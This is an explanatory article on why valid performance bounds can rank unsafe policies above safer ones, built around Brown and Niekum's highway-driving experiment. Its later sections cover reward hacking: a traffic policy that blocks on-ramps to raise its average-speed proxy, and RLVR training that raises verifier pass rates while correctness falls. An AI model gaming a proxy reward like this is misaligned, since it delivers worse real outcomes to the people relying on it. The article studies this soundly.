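# When performance bounds rank unsafe policies above safer ones

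## What is a performance bound, and why are policies ranked by it?

A performance bound is a limit on how badly a decision-making system can do. It may be an upper limit on the damage or shortfall, or a lower limit on the system's reward, and it holds either always or with a stated probability. Engineers compute such bounds for robots, self-driving cars, recommendation systems and language models, usually before they let the system act. To choose among several candidates, they can rank them by their bounds and take the top one, but that candidate may not be the safest even if all the bounds are correct.

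### Return, loss and harm

Suppose a car on a three-lane highway is moving faster than the traffic around it. At each step it can move left, move right or stay in its lane. A *state* is the situation at one step, here the car's lane and the positions of the other cars. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, such as +1 for a step without a collision and −9 for a step with one.

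The *return* of a policy is the sum of its rewards over the whole drive, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The expected return is V = E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)], where sₜ is the state at step t. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give two reasons for discounting: a factor below 1 keeps the sum finite on an endless drive, and a smaller factor puts more weight on the near future. With γ = 0.9, a driver that never hits anything has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

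*Policy loss*, also called expected value difference, is the expected return of the best possible policy minus that of the policy under evaluation. A driver that hits one car five steps into the drive has a loss of 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. If it hits the car forty steps in instead, the loss is about 0.15. *True harm* is the damage a policy does when run, measured directly, here by counting collisions. Both drives have one collision, so discounting alone can give equally harmful policies different losses.

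A performance bound can be an upper bound on a policy's loss, as in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017), or a lower bound on its return, as in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020). A lower number is better for the loss bound, and a higher number is better for the return bound. The return bound in the 2020 paper is meant to be a number that the policy's true performance reaches with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate the evaluator will tolerate.

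Anyone who knows the best possible return can convert a lower bound on return into an upper bound on loss. For example, a return of at least 7 out of a possible 10 means a loss of at most 3. This stops working when the reward function is uncertain. Suppose the best possible return is 1 under one plausible reward function and 10 under another. Driver A earns 1 under the first and 5 under the second, while driver B earns 0 and 9. A has the better worst-case return (1 against 0), but B has the smaller worst-case loss (1 against 5), so the two bounds rank the drivers in opposite orders.

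### Valid, tight, and in the right order

People often confuse three properties of bounds. A bound is *valid* if the true value does not cross it, or crosses it no more often than stated. It is *tight* if there is little *slack*, the distance between the bound and the true value. A set of bounds *orders policies correctly* if sorting policies by their bounds gives the same order as sorting them by true harm. Validity and tightness can be assessed for a single policy's bound, but ordering involves at least two policies.

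Three invented drivers show how these come apart. Suppose for the moment that loss tracks harm perfectly.

| Driver | True loss | Upper bound on loss | Slack | Place by true loss | Place by bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Hurried | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reckless | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

Every bound in the table is valid and can be relied on individually, but ranking the policies by their bounds puts the cautious driver last, behind the reckless one. A *ranking inversion* is a pair of policies whose order by bound is the opposite of their order by true harm.

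A tighter bound does not guarantee a correct ranking either. A bound that added exactly 4 to every driver's loss would rank all three correctly, even though it would be looser on average than the one in the table (4 against about 2.2). A formula that returned half of each driver's true loss would also rank them correctly, though it is not a valid upper bound for any of them.

Brown and Niekum scored validity and tightness separately when they tested their method on 200 randomly generated grid worlds, small maps on which an agent must infer the cost of different terrain from demonstrations. "Accuracy" was the share of trials in which the bound exceeded the true loss, and "bound error" was the gap between the two. They needed the second score because a method can reach perfect accuracy by always predicting a high bound. An older bound, from Syed and Schapire (2008), held in every trial, but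 its average error with a single demonstration was about 143. The scaling of rewards in those worlds caps any policy's loss at 10, so the bound gave no useful information. Brown and Niekum's own bound had an error of about 0.9 and held in 98% of trials. Neither score measures whether bounds put policies in the right order, which they examined separately in a driving task.

### What stands behind the guarantee

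A *certified* bound is proved from a model of the system. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one common form, the safety certificate, which is a function h that assigns a number to every state. The states where h is zero or more make up the safe set, which must lie inside the region the designer permits, such as the road surface at legal speeds. At every point on the edge of that set, some available control must keep h from falling. Given some smoothness conditions, a car that starts in the set can then stay in it forever, and nobody has to check every possible trajectory to prove this.

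*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) surveys model checking, a related method that explores every possible execution of a model and either confirms that all of them meet the specification or produces one that does not. The paper distinguishes model checking from falsification, a search for violations that proves nothing if it finds none. A successful proof sets an upper limit of zero on violations, but it applies only to the model, so it does not cover a real car whose tyres grip less than the modelled ones.

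A *statistical* bound is computed from samples and carries a confidence level. The simplest way to collect the samples is to run the policy. *CORE-RL* (2026) runs each combination of policy and disturbance 10,000 times, then uses the average on each measure, such as task completion, to compute a figure that the true mean exceeds with confidence 1 − δ. Often, though, the evaluator only has recordings of some other policy, and estimating a policy's performance from these is called *off-policy evaluation*. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) computes lower bounds in this setting. It notes that exact bounds, which keep the error rate at or below δ, can need prohibitive amounts of data to become tight. It instead uses bootstrapping, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the data. The resulting bounds need far less data, but the paper calls them "semi-safe"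 because their error rate only approximates δ.

A confidence bound that is valid for a policy fixed in advance may stop being valid when the same data are also used to choose the policy, as Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out in *StepCOPS*, a method for choosing among language-model configurations. Their experiment had 24 candidates. If each had an independent bound that fails 5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails would be about 71%, and a lower bound that is too high is especially likely to rank first. Methods such as theirs correct for this.

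Both certified and statistical bounds assume that someone has already written down the constraint or the score, which for many tasks is the hard part. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from demonstrations and infers a reward function that would explain them. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot watches an expert drive across a city. Copying the expert's turns wouldn't help the robot at an intersection the expert never visited. With inverse reinforcement learning, it would instead learn what the expert seems to want, such as roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. But demonstrations never single out one reward function, because infinitely many make the same behaviour optimal, including the trivial one that is zero everywhere.

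Much of this work assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists which features a state has and w holds their weights. A policy's *feature counts*, μ(π), measure how often it visits states with each feature, with later steps discounted. With γ = 0.9, a car that never leaves the right lane has a right-lane count of 10, and a single collision five steps in gives a collision count of 0.59. The policy's expected return is w·μ(π). If the demonstrator is optimal and has feature counts μ*, the policy's loss is w·(μ* − μ(π)).

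An evaluator who does not know the weights can still bound this. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, since otherwise doubling every weight would double the loss without changing what the best behaviour is. Then they look for the weights that make the loss as large as possible. The answer is to put everything on the one feature with the biggest gap, which gives the *worst-case feature-count bound*:

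loss ≤ maxᵢ |μ*ᵢ − μᵢ(π)|

The guarantee needs an optimal demonstrator and an accurate estimate of μ*, which may take many demonstrations.

The weights that produce this maximum may be very implausible given what the demonstrator did. Brown and Niekum instead use a *value-at-risk bound*. They sample many reward functions that fit the demonstrations, compute the policy's loss under each, and report a high quantile of those losses, such as the 95th percentile, with a margin for the limited number of samples. The probability is over reward functions, so a 95% bound does not mean that 95% of drives go well.

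### Why evaluators rank by bounds

The case for using performance bounds is fairly strong. Sometimes the true reward is unavailable, so a policy's average score can't be calculated even in principle. Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that learns to lift patients out of bed by watching people do it. They would want an upper bound on how far the robot could fall short of what the demonstrator was trying to do before anyone uses it. If that bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

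Trials can also be expensive or dangerous. A poor policy on a manufacturing robot may slow production or, as Hanna and colleagues put it, "harm humans working around it". *CoinDICE* (2020) makes the same point about healthcare, recommendation and education.

Caution is another reason to rank policies by a bound. An estimate from little data can look good by luck, so a careful chooser lowers it to account for uncertainty. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the typical rule, which subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each estimate, chooses the policy with the highest result, and keeps the current policy if no candidate's result beats it. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) adopts a new policy only if the evaluator can certify, with high probability, that it outperforms the old one.

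Most of these reasons support checking a policy's bound against a threshold, which requires less than ranking policies by their bounds. If the maximum acceptable loss is 4.5, only the hurried driver of the three invented drivers passes. Its true loss of 3 is within the limit, as the bound guaranteed, although the evaluator has rejected the cautious driver, whose true loss is a third as large. A valid bound is enough for this use, but validity alone doesn't justify ranking the reckless driver, with a bound of 5.5, above the cautious one, with a bound of 6.

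*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) similarly distinguishes estimating a policy's value from ranking policies. It describes selection by lower bounds as the conventional wisdom, motivated by safety, and reports that it does not always reduce regret, the gap between the best policy available and the best one on the evaluator's shortlist.

Ranking policies by their bounds can fail because some bounds are looser than others. A safe policy with a loose bound can rank below a harmful one with a tight bound. This happened to a collision-free driver in Brown and Niekum's driving task when they used the worst-case feature-count bound.

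Ranking policies by a bound can also fail, even when the bound has no slack, because the bounded quantity is not the harm. On the invented highway, a driver that hits one car at step 5 has a loss of 5.9, while a driver that hits three cars, at steps 40, 50 and 60, has a loss of 0.22. A perfect bound on loss therefore ranks the second driver as much safer. In their work on language models, Shihab and colleagues certify a score from a fixed jury of five AI judges, and they state that the guarantee does not extend directly to human safety.

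They also prove an inequality that separates sampling error from this kind of mismatch. It applies to a simpler selector than StepCOPS, one that picks the policy with the highest lower bound on its poor outcomes. Measured on real outcomes, the chosen policy falls short of the best candidate by at most a sampling term plus twice the largest mismatch between score and outcome. More data shrinks the sampling term but does not reduce the mismatch.

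## What happened when a bound ranked colliding drivers above a safe one?

For their driving task, Brown and Niekum built three drivers whose safety they already knew. They computed two kinds of bound for each driver and compared the rankings with the number of collisions. The worst-case feature-count bound gave the lowest rank to the only driver that never crashed.

### The simulator, the drivers and the results

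The simulator has the same three lanes, fast-moving car and three possible moves as the earlier highway example, plus an off-road strip on each side. Other cars appear at random at the top of the screen.

Twelve yes-or-no features describe each state. Five give the car's position, and three show whether it is colliding with, tailgating or trailing another car. The last four show whether moving into either neighbouring lane would lead to a collision or to tailgating. The reward depends only on the position and collision features, so a driver can react to tailgating but no reward function in the experiment can penalise it. The discount factor is 0.9.

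The drivers learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Brown and Niekum wrote a separate reward function for each one to produce the behaviour they wanted:

- *Right-safe* avoids other cars and stays on the highway, but prefers the right lane.
- *On-road* stays on the highway, changes lanes at random and ignores other cars.
- *Nasty* stays on the highway and tries to hit other cars.

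They produced the demonstration in the same way. It was a single 100-step drive in which the car changed lanes at random without hitting anything or leaving the highway. The value-at-risk bound used the 95th percentile of loss, with 95% confidence. The figures below are averages over 20 repetitions, with each driver's rank in brackets. Lower is better for both bounds.

| Driver | Collisions | True place | Feature-count bound | Value-at-risk bound |
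|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 1 | 5.51 (3) | 0.85 (1) |
| On-road | 13.65 | 2 | 1.93 (1) | 1.09 (2) |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 3 | 4.11 (2) | 2.44 (3) |

The feature-count bound ranked the two dangerous drivers in the right order but put the safe driver below both. An evaluator who picked the driver with the best bound would have chosen one that ignores traffic. The value-at-risk bound ranked all three correctly.

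A fixed cutoff would not have helped much either. If the evaluator had accepted any driver with a feature-count bound of at most 2, only the on-road driver would have passed.

### Deriving the feature-count bound

Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the bound line by line. Write dᵢ = μ*ᵢ − μᵢ(π) for the gap between the demonstrator's count of feature i and the policy's count. Then:

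loss = Σ wᵢdᵢ ≤ Σ |wᵢ||dᵢ| ≤ maxᵢ|dᵢ| × Σ |wᵢ| = maxᵢ|dᵢ|

The first equality is the earlier formula for loss, w·(μ* − μ(π)), written out feature by feature. The next step drops the signs, so a gain on one feature can no longer cancel a shortfall on another. The third step replaces every gap with the largest one, which is a case of Hölder's inequality. The absolute values of the weights sum to 1, so only the largest gap remains.

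In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Brown and Niekum (2017) reach the same answer by treating the question as a budgeting problem, in which all the weight goes to the feature where the policy and the demonstrator differ most. The weight is negative if the policy has more of that feature than the demonstrator, and positive if it has less.

Some choice of weights reaches the maximum, so no smaller bound would hold for every choice. Brown points out that this bound is tighter than an earlier one from Abbeel and Ng (2004), which used the Euclidean length of the whole list of gaps. With gaps of 3 and 4, the older bound would be 5 and this one would be 4. The formula assumes almost nothing about the reward, and it can't be improved without assuming more.

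### Reconstructing the three numbers

The published table has no feature counts, but we can use simple arithmetic to reconstruct roughly where each bound came from. This assumes that the collision figures are totals per 100 steps (the length of the demonstration) and that collisions happen at a steady rate.

The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so over a long drive its five position counts sum to 10, the total discounted time. A demonstrator that divides its time evenly among three lanes has a count of about 3.3 for each lane and zero for the off-road strips and collisions.

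The **right-safe** driver has no collisions and stays on the highway, so its bound of 5.51 must come from the time it spends in a particular lane. If the demonstrator's right-lane count was about 3.3, right-safe's was about 8.8, so it spent nearly nine-tenths of its discounted time in the right lane. The reward function behind the bound gives −1 for every step in that lane and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't penalize collisions.

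The nasty driver has 42.75 collisions per 100 steps, which gives a discounted collision count of about 4.3. The demonstrator's count is zero, so the gap is also about 4.3, close to the bound of 4.11. The true gap can't exceed the bound, but slightly fewer collisions in the first few steps, which discounting weights most, would explain the difference. The worst-case reward for nasty is therefore the sensible one, −1 for each step in collision.

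The collision gap for the on-road policy is only about 1.4, so a lane gap must have set its bound of 1.93. On-road and the demonstrator both change lanes at random, so their lane counts should be similar in the long run. But the first 10 steps of a drive carry about 65% of the discounted weight, and the first 22 carry about 90%. The bound therefore depends mostly on the first 20 or so steps of a 100-step demonstration, and a car can easily spend more than its share of those steps in one lane.

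If the true reward penalises only collisions, a driver's loss is its discounted collision count, and the slack can be worked out:

| Driver | Bound | Loss if only collisions matter | Slack | Feature that sets the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 5.51 | 0 | 5.5 | Right lane |
| On-road | 1.93 | about 1.4 | about 0.6 | A lane |
| Nasty | 4.11 | about 4.3 | near zero | Collision |

The safest driver has by far the most slack, and that doesn't depend on the assumption about 100 steps. Right-safe's loss is zero however long the drives were, so its slack is its full bound, 5.51. The other two drivers' slack cannot exceed their bounds, 1.93 and 4.11. The assumption matters more for nasty. If the figures were totals per 200 steps, its collision gap would be about 2.1 and a lane would have set its bound too. The window cannot be much shorter than 100 steps, because the collision gap would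 then exceed the bound.

Under this reward, all three feature-count bounds are also valid. The demonstration contains no collisions, so the estimate of the demonstrator's collision count is exact even with one drive. A driver's loss is then its collision gap, which can't be larger than its largest gap.

Brown and Niekum explain the inversion by the collision feature being active less often than the lane features, which makes the colliding drivers' use of the road look closer to the demonstrator's. In their February 2018 conference slides, they wrote that the bound "is misled by state-occupancies". This explanation is right for on-road, which collides in roughly one step in seven. It is less convincing for nasty, which on this reconstruction collides more often than a car wandering evenly across the road would be in any one lane. Nasty ranked above right-safe because right-safe's strong preference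 for one lane produced a larger gap than nasty's colliding 43% of the time.

More demonstrations would probably not have fixed this, because the order of the bounds would have stayed the same. The extra demonstrations would average out the accidental lane gap and lower on-road's bound towards 1.4. Nasty's would stay at about 4.3 and right-safe's at about 5.5, because right-safe really drives differently from the demonstrator.

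The worst-case reward for right-safe also conflicts with the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. If the right lane were the only thing worth avoiding, an optimal demonstrator would have stayed out of it. This one presumably spent about a third of its time there, which the feature-count bound does not take into account.

### How much one experiment can show

The experiment shows that this kind of inversion can happen in a simple and fairly natural task, but it is weak evidence about how often. It compared only three drivers, all extreme, and their true order was fixed by design. Real candidates are more likely to be several reasonable drivers with slightly different collision rates.

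The ranking also depends heavily on the style of the demonstration. If the demonstrator had kept to the right lane throughout, right-safe's bound would fall to about 1.2 on the same reconstruction, and right-safe would rank first because it shared the demonstrator's lane preference. On-road and nasty would both have a right-lane gap of about 6.7, larger than either one's collision gap, so their bounds would be tied even though nasty has three times as many collisions.

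The success of the value-at-risk bound also deserves some caution. A random ranking of three drivers would be right one time in six. The averages for right-safe and on-road differ by only 0.24, and the table gives no measure of spread, so the order may have been wrong in some of the 20 repetitions.

It's also unclear whether the value-at-risk bounds were valid. Brown and Niekum deliberately avoided choosing an "ad hoc" true reward for this task, so there is no true loss to check the bounds against. If only collisions mattered, nasty's loss would be about 4.3, well above its value-at-risk bound of 2.44. The bound would hold only if collisions had less than about 0.6 of the total weight, with the rest on something like leaving the road. So the value-at-risk method may have understated the worst driver's loss even though it ranked the drivers correctly, whereas the method with valid bounds ranked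 them badly.

A grid-world experiment gives some indirect evidence that slack runs out as policies get worse. Brown and Niekum took the optimal policy in 200 of their grid worlds and changed its action to a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 squares. With one demonstration, every bound held for the unaltered policies. As the policies got worse, every bound except the 99th-percentile value-at-risk bound held less often. This fits the pattern among the three drivers, although the experiment measured how often bounds held and did not rank the policies.

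Brown's dissertation reprints the driving table with the same numbers and points to public code and videos of the drivers. The code makes the experiment easier to repeat, but the reprinted table is not a replication. A later chapter applies the value-at-risk bound to another highway simulator, in which the researchers demonstrated safe driving by keyboard. They computed the bound separately for different starting states to find situations where the learned policy might do badly and the car should ask for help. As the demonstration grew from 5 to 10 to 20 steps, the requests for help shifted towards rarer situations. This is a sensible use of the bound, but it doesn't rank policies, so it can't show whether the inversion recurs.

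The dissertation also warns that much of its work assumes a system has the right reward features or can learn them, and that detecting inadequate features is a hard problem with few proposed solutions. In the driving task, tailgating is an obvious candidate for a missing feature. Two drivers with the same lane and collision counts would get identical bounds from both methods, even if one followed other cars much more closely.

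## Why can a correct bound put policies in the wrong order?

An upper bound on a policy's loss is the true loss plus the slack. Write L for the loss, s for the slack and U for the bound, so that U = L + s. In a valid bound, s is never negative. Suppose policy A is safer than policy B, which for now means that L(A) < L(B). The bound ranks A below B when U(A) > U(B). Replacing each U with L + s and rearranging gives:

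s(A) − s(B) > L(B) − L(A)

The left side is A's extra slack, and the right side is A's advantage in true loss. So a safer policy ranks lower exactly when its extra slack exceeds its advantage.

For example, suppose policy A has a loss of 1 and a slack of 4, and policy B has a loss of 3 and a slack of 1. Their bounds are 5 and 4, so B ranks first even though A's loss is 2 lower, because A's slack is 3 higher. In the driving experiment, the right-safe driver's loss was about 1.4 lower than the on-road driver's, but its slack was about 4.9 higher.

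Tightening a bound can make a correct ranking wrong. If A's slack were 2.5, A's bound would be 3.5 and B's would be 4, which is the correct order. If a better analysis of B then cut its slack from 1 to 0.4, B's bound would drop to 3.4 and B would wrongly move to first place.

The same algebra covers optimistic bounds, which limit how *well* a policy can do, but here extra slack raises a policy's rank. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study an example from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model to produce answers that pass an automatic check, called the verifier. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The pass rate is then an upper bound on the rate of correct answers, and the slack is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. If the pass rate rises from 60% to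 70% while the slack rises from 5% to 20%, the rate of correct answers falls from 55% to 50%.

Let p be the pass rate and q the share of passing answers that are wrong, so the rate of correct answers is p(1 − q). Moya and colleagues study an idealised model of training in which p never falls. They prove that training produces a later policy with a higher pass rate but a lower rate of correct answers if and only if, at some moment, p·dq/dt > (1 − q)·dp/dt. The left side is the correctness lost as passing answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from passing more often. In their language-model experiment, the pass rate rose while correctness fell.

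### What rules an inversion out

A bound ranks policies correctly if it has the same slack for every policy, as with the earlier bound that added 4 to every driver's loss. It also ranks them correctly if slack never shrinks as loss grows, as with a bound that is always twice the loss. The feature-count bound met neither condition in the driving task, where it gave the most slack to the driver with no collisions.

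A large enough gap between two upper bounds can also show which policy is safer. Suppose the evaluator knows that no policy has more slack than S. If B's bound exceeds A's by more than S, then A is safer, because B's slack can account for at most S of the gap. In the example with bounds of 5 and 4, the gap is 1 and S is at least 4, so the bounds don't show which policy is safer. In the driving task, the largest gap between any two feature-count bounds was about 3.6, less than right-safe's slack of 5.5, so none of the three comparisons would have passed this test.

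The most general test needs a lower bound on loss as well as an upper one. If A's upper bound is below B's lower bound, A's true loss is lower than B's, so A is safer. The test with S is a special case, because U(B) − S is a lower bound on B's loss. If each bound holds with 95% probability, both hold with at least 90% probability, and comparing many policies at once needs a further correction.

The worst-case feature-count method can't supply a useful lower limit because it allows weights that are zero for everything except the off-road strips. Neither the demonstrator nor any of the three drivers goes there, so every driver's loss is zero under those weights.

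Separate bounds on two policies can also overlap when one policy is certain to be better. Suppose policy A loses between 1 and 5, depending on an unknown weight, and policy B always loses exactly 1 more than A. B's range of 2 to 6 overlaps A's, but A is better whatever the weight is. Song and Marrero (2026) point out in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* that comparing actions under the same uncertain parameters keeps shared terms that separate bounds can lose.

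For feature-based rewards, the comparison under shared weights is L(B) − L(A) = w·(μ(A) − μ(B)). Reversing the sign of every weight reverses the sign of this difference, so if a set of weights favours one policy, the reversed weights favour the other. Without some restriction on the weights, nobody can prove from feature counts that one driver is safer than another, even when one of them is trying to hit cars.

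Evaluators usually don't know the slack, and collecting more of the same data may not reveal it. Moya and colleagues prove this for RLVR. The complete training record has the same distribution whether or not the verifier accepts wrong answers, so any alarm based on that record goes off equally often in both cases. They propose auditing some accepted answers for correctness. In the driving task, the equivalent is to run the drivers and count collisions.

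### How the list of features changes the order

The feature-count bound uses the largest single gap because it fixes the sum of the absolute weights. Fixing the sum of the squared weights instead gives the Euclidean length of the list of gaps, and capping each weight at 1 gives the sum of all the gaps. These formulas can rank policies differently. A policy with gaps of 5, 0 and 0 has a worse maximum than one with gaps of 3, 3 and 3, but a better sum.

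If the earlier reconstruction of the feature counts is right, using the sum of the gaps or their Euclidean length would still have ranked the safe driver, right-safe, below on-road. A car is always in some lane, so right-safe's surplus of 5.5 in the right lane means a total shortfall of 5.5 in the others. Its gaps therefore sum to about 11, compared with about 5.2 for on-road. Their Euclidean length is at least 6.7, compared with at most about 3.1 for on-road.

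Changing the units helps. Suppose the evaluator multiplies the collision feature by k and leaves the lane features unchanged. Once k reaches about 1.3, nasty's collision gap exceeds right-safe's lane gap and nasty ranks last. On-road's collision gap is only about 1.4 before scaling, so k must be above about 4 for it to exceed right-safe's lane gap too. All three drivers are then in the right order.

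But the multiplier is a value judgement that comes from the evaluator, not from the demonstration. The weights still have to sum to 1, so scaling up the collision feature lets the worst-case reward penalise a step in collision four times as heavily as a step in the wrong lane. That is sensible, but an evaluator willing to make that judgement could have ranked the drivers by collisions directly.

The evaluator can make the same judgement without noticing when dividing up the features. Merging the three lanes into one "on the highway" feature removes every lane gap and changes the bounds to roughly 0, 1.4 and 4.3, which is the correct order. Splitting collisions into four equally common kinds, by which corner of the car is hit, cuts nasty's collision gap to about 1.1, so nasty would probably get a better bound for the same crashes.

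Rare events cause a similar problem. A feature's count depends on how often the event happens, not on how bad it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, an event that occurs once in 1,000 steps has a count of about 0.01. If the demonstrator never causes it, a difference in lane use of just over 0.1% of driving time outweighs it. For that event to outweigh right-safe's lane preference, the multiplier would have to be about 550. The factor of 4 in this experiment is unusually small because on-road collides in about one step in seven, far more often than any driver an evaluator would seriously consider.

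A harm with no feature in the reward, like tailgating in the driving task, in effect has a multiplier of zero, so the bound leaves it out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a cleaning robot to show how much a reward can omit before it puts plans in the wrong order. The robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never scores a plan higher than one the owner values more. But if the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic (worth 1 to the owner) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2).

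Their rule of thumb is that omissions are safe if everything omitted, taken together, matters less than any single thing included. This condition is hard to meet in safety work, where the unlisted harm may be the worst one. They also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed in 2020 that when returns diminish and each further gain in one thing requires giving up more of another, optimising a reward that leaves out a relevant feature can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes this work as finding conditions under which every proxy missing one attribute is catastrophic.

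### When two objectives order policies alike

A *proxy* is a reward function that stands in for the true one. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two reward functions strictly rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, which is a ranking inversion. Their main theorem is that inversions are nearly unavoidable when the set of policies is rich enough. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two reward functions have no inversion on such a set, then either they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

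"Rich enough" means the set contains an open set: some policy, together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it only slightly. An open set is enough because it has room for a small step in any direction. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has one direction in which return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other.

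The problem remains even if we consider only good policies. The theorem still applies to all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, and to all nearly deterministic policies.

Evaluators usually have a finite shortlist of policies, and that case is different. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, some proxy changes the ranking by adding or removing ties, without reversing any pair or tying all the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward function gives the same order, the reverse order or a complete tie. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so an evaluator still has to check whether the proxy at hand is suitable.

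Reward functions usually depend only on the current state and action, and some orders of policies also can't come from any reward function of this kind. Skalse and colleagues studied an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, where such reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders.

The theorem is about reward functions. The feature-count bound takes the largest of several absolute gaps, so it isn't a reward function, but the argument still applies locally. Near most policies, a single feature has the largest gap, and small changes to the policy move the bound only through that feature's count. The bound therefore ranks nearby policies exactly as a reward on that one feature would. Unless the true reward ranks them the same way, some small change lowers the bound and raises the true loss. For right-safe, one such change would be to spend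 slightly less time in the right lane and occasionally hit a car.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to errors about how the world works. It compares two models of what each action leads to, such as a simulator and reality. On any policy set that contains an open set, either the two models give the same ranking, one of them ranks all policies equal, or they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders (an inversion). The conditions that guarantee a safe proxy on a finite shortlist of policies do not guarantee a similarly safe model.

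None of this shows how serious the inversions are. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable isn't enough to determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as arguably too strict, since a tiny inversion between two strange policies counts as much as a disaster.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a later paper, limits how strongly two models can disagree about the order of two policies. Suppose the models' estimates of return differ by at most B for every policy. Then one model cannot rate A above C by more than B while the other rates C above A by more than B. Those two margins would add up to more than 2B, but their sum can be at most the difference between the models' estimates for A plus the difference for C, and each difference is at most B.

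The size of B depends heavily on how much weight the return gives to distant rewards. For example, rewards might lie between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities might be off by at most one percentage point in total variation (the largest error in the probability of any set of next states). The paper's formula then gives B ≈ 0.83 out of a maximum return of 10 with a discount factor of 0.9, and about 50 out of 100 with a factor of 0.99. The paper also constructs a case that reaches the limit exactly, so a model can be very accurate at each step while its estimates still badly misorder two policies over a long horizon.

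*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from three changes to a reward function that preserve the order of all policies. The first multiplies the reward by a positive number. The second moves reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. The third, *potential shaping*, adds terms that cancel along any path except for a constant set by the starting state. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of these changes.

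The ordinary numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. A very small reward function and its negative can be arbitrarily close, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. STARC metrics remove the differences that don't affect the ranking before measuring the distance. The true return lost by preferring the wrong policy in any pair, as a share of the full range of returns, is then at most a constant times that distance. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two older metrics, EPIC and DARD. However, computing the distance requires the true reward function, which was missing in the driving task.

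In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) think it is unrealistic to demand a perfect order. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations an ordinary *base policy* encounters. In one of their tests, which uses a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive normally. But a policy trained only to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic moved freely. Its true reward was about −57,000, compared with about −2,300 for the base policy.

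They also prove a lower bound on true improvement over the base policy. With r for the correlation and improvements measured in standard deviations, it is:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here χ² measures how much the policy's distribution of time differs from the base policy's. Suppose r = 0.8. A policy that improves the proxy by 1 with χ² = 1 has a bound of 0.5. A policy that improves it by 2 with χ² = 9 has a bound of 0.25 and ranks lower, even if its true improvement is larger. The bound is correct for both, but it is more conservative for policies that behave less like the base policy. The feature-count bound similarly penalised right-safe for not driving like the demonstrator.

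This pessimism can still help during training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy with a penalty based on this bound. In the traffic simulator, the best version scored about −1,150, better than the base policy.

### Is the worst-case ranking wrong, or only misread?

The feature-count ranking has a good defence as a *minimax* rule, which chooses the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. It was never meant to order drivers by actual harm. Someone who had no idea what the demonstrator cared about might reasonably prefer on-road, which has the lowest upper bound on its loss.

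The rule also limits how much worse a wrong choice can be. If B has the lowest bound but A is the safest, then L(B) ≤ U(B) ≤ U(A) = L(A) + s(A), so B's loss exceeds A's by at most the slack in A's bound. In the driving task, though, this guarantee would have allowed an excess loss of up to 5.5.

I think the defence shows that the rule is coherent, but not that its ranking is very informative about safety. The rule's obvious weakness, as Brown and Niekum point out, is that it fully considers weights nobody believes. A defender can reply that the evaluator should exclude those weights and apply minimax to the rest.

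That reply is right in principle, but a mild exclusion isn't enough here. If the evaluator assumes that a step in collision is bad, and at least as important as a step in any particular lane, the worst-case losses on the same reconstruction become about 1.7 for on-road, 2.8 for right-safe and 4.3 for nasty. Nasty is now last, but on-road, which ignores traffic, still ranks above right-safe, which never crashes. The order is correct only if the evaluator assumes that collisions matter at least four to five times as much as lanes, and minimax doesn't supply that number.

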